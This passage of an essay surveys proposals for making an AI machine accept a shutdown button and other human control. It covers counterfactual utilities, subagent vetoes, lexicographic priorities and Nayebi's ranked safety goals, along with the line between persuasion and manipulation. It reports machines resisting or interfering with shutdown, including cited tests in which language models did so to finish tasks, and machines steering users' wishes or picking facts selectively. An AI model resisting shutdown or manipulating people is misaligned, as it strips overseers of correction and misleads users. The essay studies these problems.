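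For the stop button, tailcalled stood by the reply that a quick shutdown leaves little time for unfamiliar situations, and specified that the machine should stop even if the person then has second thoughts. I find this plausible as long as the machine rarely gives anyone a reason to stop it, because an ordinary month then looks much like a simulation in which nobody tries to stop it.

tailcalled conceded that, beyond the button, the approach "gets exponentially worse" when people want continuous control or need to convey several bits. tailcalled still expected that counterfactuals about what people want would be essential, but thought at least one unrelated piece was missing.

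Designers could accept this limit and use the counterfactual only for the button, leaving food orders to the machine's ordinary goal, V. But if V rewards delivering what people ask for, the machine will do best by persuading everyone to ask for toast.

### Attempts at repair

tailcalled considered scoring the machine by its worst result over all the counterfactuals instead of its average, but expected the worst cases to be extreme and unhelpful. If one simulated guest demands a dish that nobody can cook, every policy scores zero in the worst case, and the designers can't tell a good policy from a bad one.

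They could also make the simulated people more realistic by letting the machine's behaviour affect when people react. tailcalled rejected this too, because it would give the machine back some of the influence over people's wishes that the counterfactual was meant to remove.

A more complicated repair combines realistic reactions with *myopia*, which here means ignoring some of a policy's effects. The designers observe how people react to the current policy, then look for a better one while treating those reactions as fixed. Suppose guests get bored with the food they have been eating. After a month of spicy food, a mild menu scores 0.8 and a spicy one 0.4, and after a month of mild food the scores are reversed. Designers who always choose the best menu for the latest reactions will switch between the two forever.

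To avoid such cycles, tailcalled suggested choosing the policy π with the highest

u(π, π) − max u(p, π),

where u(p, π) is the score of policy p when people react as they would to π, and the maximum is over all policies p. This measures how far π falls short of the best response to the reactions it produces. The spicy and mild menus both get −0.4, while a machine that mixes them equally could get 0.

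But the measure can also favour a bad policy. Suppose guests who get nothing but toast come to want nothing else. Toast scores 0.3, but no other menu would please those guests more, so its shortfall is 0. A varied menu that scores 0.9 where 0.95 was possible has a shortfall of 0.05, so the measure ranks it below toast. tailcalled had doubts about the measure and noted that it changes the problem being solved.

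Later, tailcalled proposed combining counterfactuals with conditions. To condition on something is to look only at the cases where it happens anyway, without forcing it. Let S be the condition that people really do want to stop the machine, and F the condition that they don't. The subscripts s and f still mark what the designers impose. People's control under a condition C is then

Control(C) = E[B_s | C] + E[V_f | C],

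and the machine maximises Control(S) + Control(F).

Condition S might cover evenings when Mira has smelled smoke. E[B_s | S] is then her average success at stopping the machine on those evenings if she tries, and E[V_f | S] is how well the machine does its work on average if she leaves it alone. Mira already has her usual reasons to press the button on these evenings, so the designers no longer have to simulate her running for it without a reason. Because they change less, the simulations stay closer to real life.

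tailcalled saw two remaining faults. The method may give odd results when small causes have large effects. If Mira's wish to stop the machine depends on a chance remark at a noisy party, the designers can't easily impose the opposite wish and leave the rest of the evening as it was.

The condition also makes the situations that count depend on the machine's policy again. Both conditions always have equal weight, but the machine's behaviour affects which evenings fall under each. tailcalled imagined a machine that does something dangerous in full public view. The machine is also scored on cases in which nobody wants to stop it, and those would have to involve something as strange as a black hole swallowing the Earth, so its policy would score badly. tailcalled did not think this was a sane reason for a machine to behave well, and wanted a more principled one.

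Another repair, *lower-bounded counterfactual corrigibility*, starts from Jessica Taylor's design, whose fixed weights for "pressed" and "not pressed" lead to the bad bets described earlier.

One could instead weight each case by its probability. The machine would then prepare almost entirely for a press when it sees Mira's finger on the button. But if its model of the world is wrong and gives a press almost no probability, shutting down will count for almost nothing. People most need a stop button when the machine has gone wrong in a way like this.

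The lower-bounded version therefore maximises

a·v_ensure + (1 − a)·v_learn,

where v_learn weights the cases by their probability and v_ensure covers only cases in which the button is pressed. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the least weight that shutting down can ever have.

If a is 0.1 and the machine estimates a 99 per cent chance that someone presses the button, shutting down gets a weight of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.991. If it estimates a 0.1 per cent chance, the weight is still about 0.101. The machine will then pay about 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if someone presses the button, although it estimates that the ticket is worth a tenth of a cent.

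Raising a makes the machine shut down more reliably but bet worse, lowering it does the reverse, and no value avoids both problems. The machine may also put too much effort into learning the state of the button, and treat people badly to learn a little more about it. Even if these problems were solved, the button would convey only one bit of information, which is whether it has been pressed.

### Putting control before the task

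Some recent designs give up the single weighted sum. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) describes a machine with two subagents that must agree on every action. One pursues the ordinary task and plans as if no one will press the shutdown button. The other aims to shut down and plans as if someone will press it. If they don't agree, the machine takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

Each subagent is sure it is right about the button, so both should accept a deal that gives control to whichever turns out to be right. Until then, the second subagent would veto any action by the machine that would make a later shutdown worse than the default.

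To allow for a press at any time, the design needs one subagent for each moment when the first press could come, and one more for no press. Ten evenings require 11 subagents. The post also suggests how to extend the design to richer instructions, with one subagent for every possible sequence. If Mira can choose among five dishes on each of ten evenings, the design needs 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 subagents, which is the same multiplication problem that troubled tailcalled.

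If doing nothing suits the second subagent perfectly, it will veto everything. A commenter worried that it would also block any investment with immediate drawbacks and later benefits, since it always expects to be switched off before the benefits arrive. The reply was that this depends on exactly what the second subagent cares about, which nobody has yet specified.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) puts the shutdown instruction strictly above the task. It uses a *lexicographic* ordering, in which the machine compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. No amount of good shopping can therefore outweigh a refusal to stop. With ordinary numbers, enough success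 at one thing can always make up for failure at another, which is why a machine with tailcalled's formula should block the button if V is on a large enough scale.

A strict ordering is too strong when applied literally to uncertain outcomes. A machine that followed it would give up any amount of shopping for the smallest increase in the chance of a successful shutdown, and might spend every evening drying the floor in front of the button.

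*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this by penalising changes. Its machine has five goals, in order of priority: wait for permission, leave the off switch as usable as it would have been if the machine had done nothing, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. It therefore gains nothing by drying the floor. But the same rule would penalise it for repairing a wire that a mouse had chewed, which tailcalled's machine had a good reason to do.

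The priorities come from gaps between the weights. Suppose the task can be worth anything from −1 to 1, and the five goals have weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Acting without permission lowers the score on the first goal from 1 to −1, which reduces the weighted total by 20. The most the machine could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so disobeying still lowers the total. The proof that the machine waits for permission does not require the person to be rational.

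The machine asks Mira before each action, so over time she gives it many bits of information without anyone having to simulate a separate Mira for every combination of answers. But answering takes up her attention, since a shopping list of 30 items could mean 30 requests for permission.

A machine that waits for permission isn't guaranteed to do any good. Nayebi proves that control and benefit are independent, so a machine can obey perfectly and still do harm on average, or do good while resisting control. To show that his machine benefits people, he assumes that the person is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, and so refuses whenever going ahead would be worse by her own values. For a series of actions, the guarantee also requires the worst expected benefit across time to be at least as large as the most that one action could be worth, a very demanding condition. The paper presents the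 design as a framework, not a ready solution for current language models, whose developers would have to learn the five goals from data.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a machine whose overriding aim is to empower certain people to guide, correct and control it. Control then no longer competes with the task, but someone still has to define empowerment. Harms had proposed a formula, which he later withdrew because it could reward a machine for making the world worse. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview recorded in October 2025, essentially no experiments had followed from the idea.

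Tests of existing models show why the priority has to be more than an instruction. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. Most were more likely to do so when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that should take precedence over a user's.

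### When the press is a mistake

All these designs act on what Mira does, which may not be what she wants. She may fall on the button, or press it because her brother threatens her. She may smell a neighbour's barbecue and think her dinner is on fire.

She may also have no wish either way. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who must choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to a machine, because she may choose differently each time. This gives the machine less reason to defer to her if it treats her instructions only as evidence of her preferences. To prevent this, they count her as preferring shutdown whenever she says "shut down". They concede that this simple rule would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of people's preferences.

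The best reply to the objection is that obeying a mistaken press usually does little harm, while ignoring a justified one may do a great deal. Suppose nine presses in ten are mistaken and obeying each of them loses 1, while obeying the tenth prevents a loss of L. A machine that always obeys loses 9 for every ten presses. A machine that judges each press for itself, and is right 95 per cent of the time, loses 0.45 on average by obeying mistaken presses and 0.05L by ignoring justified ones. Always obeying is therefore better when L is greater than 171. Even this calculation overestimates the machine that judges for itself, because people most need the button when the machine's judgement has failed.

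The reply works only if stopping does little harm. If the machine is holding the ladder while Mira changes a light bulb, it should not let go if she presses the button by accident. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires shutdown only in specified circumstances, and accepts any request to shut down, with or without a button. But someone has to choose those circumstances by judging which interruptions would be worse than letting the machine continue. That judgement is easy in the ladder case, and most people would agree on it.

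The reply also doesn't address cases where no press occurs. If Mira doesn't know the machine has been buying cheap cake, she has no reason to stop it, so her not pressing doesn't mean she approves.

Pressure also makes it matter whose attempts count. *Stop button* defines its counterfactuals by whether "a human" or "no human" tries to press the button. tailcalled points out that, taken strictly, this would let the machine run only with the consent of all humanity. The designers could count only one person or the people nearby, but tailcalled didn't know which was best. Mira's brother can still threaten her if only her attempts count, and counting everyone in the house would let him press the button himself.

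### Telling persuasion from manipulation

The machine could point out the cheap cake to Mira, but whatever it tells her may also influence whether she stops it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the usual rule that a machine must not cause people to shut it down, because the machine should be free to warn them if its plan would lead to a catastrophe. The designers then have to permit a truthful warning but forbid a frightening lie, although either may make Mira press the shutdown button.

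The difference may depend on what is good for Mira. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI system that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may be helpful if the system gives it because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be manipulation if the system gives it mainly to satisfy their insurer's rules. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines persuasion and manipulation partly as influence that is often against a person's best interests. To apply such a definition to Mira, a machine would have to infer her interests, which the button was meant to avoid.

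Harms tried to measure manipulation without judging anyone's values. He compared the values a person would have under the machine's policy with those she would have if it did nothing, and penalised any difference. By this measure, a conversation about the history of philosophy could count as manipulation if it changed her mind. The measure would also discourage the machine from protecting her against other people's manipulation, since her values would then differ from those she would have if it did nothing. Harms recognised these faults and knew of no better formula.

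The best answer defines manipulation by how it works, not by whether it benefits the person. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's capacity to reason. In rational persuasion, the goals are transparent, and the person changes her mind only if the evidence holds up when she examines it. If the machine tells Mira how much sugar a cake contains, she can check the label. If it waits until she is exhausted and tells her that her friends will despise her for eating the cake, it is manipulating her, even if she would be better off without the cake. An observer can often tell these apart without knowing whether she values health more than pleasure.

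Nayebi's truthfulness requirement is a partial version of this answer. The machine scores 1 if everything it says is true of the situation and −1 otherwise, which can be calculated without knowing Mira's values. True statements can still mislead, and Nayebi's fourth goal is meant to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. But buying a cake is easy to reverse, so a selective account of its ingredients might pass both tests.

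Even an honest machine has to choose what to mention. Suppose it knows a hundred true things about a plan and Mira has time to read ten. If the ten it chooses leave out what she cares about most, they would bypass her judgement as effectively as a lie, but the designers can't recognise the omission without knowing what she cares about. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that researchers disagree in practice about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

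Giving the machine that knowledge also carries a risk. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for systems that learn each person's preferences, but warns that they would also learn which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that person. Over time they could shift what people want towards what suits the system or its owners. A machine that knows less about Mira is worse at choosing both the ten facts she needs and the ten most likely to win her over.

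The definition based on process therefore greatly reduces the need to know people's values when there is little to explain, but doesn't remove it. To use a stop button well, Mira mainly needs to know that it works and what the machine is doing. The designers could have the machine report its purchases in a fixed format that she chooses. If she has to approve a forty-page plan, the machine must write a summary, and someone has to decide what belongs in it.
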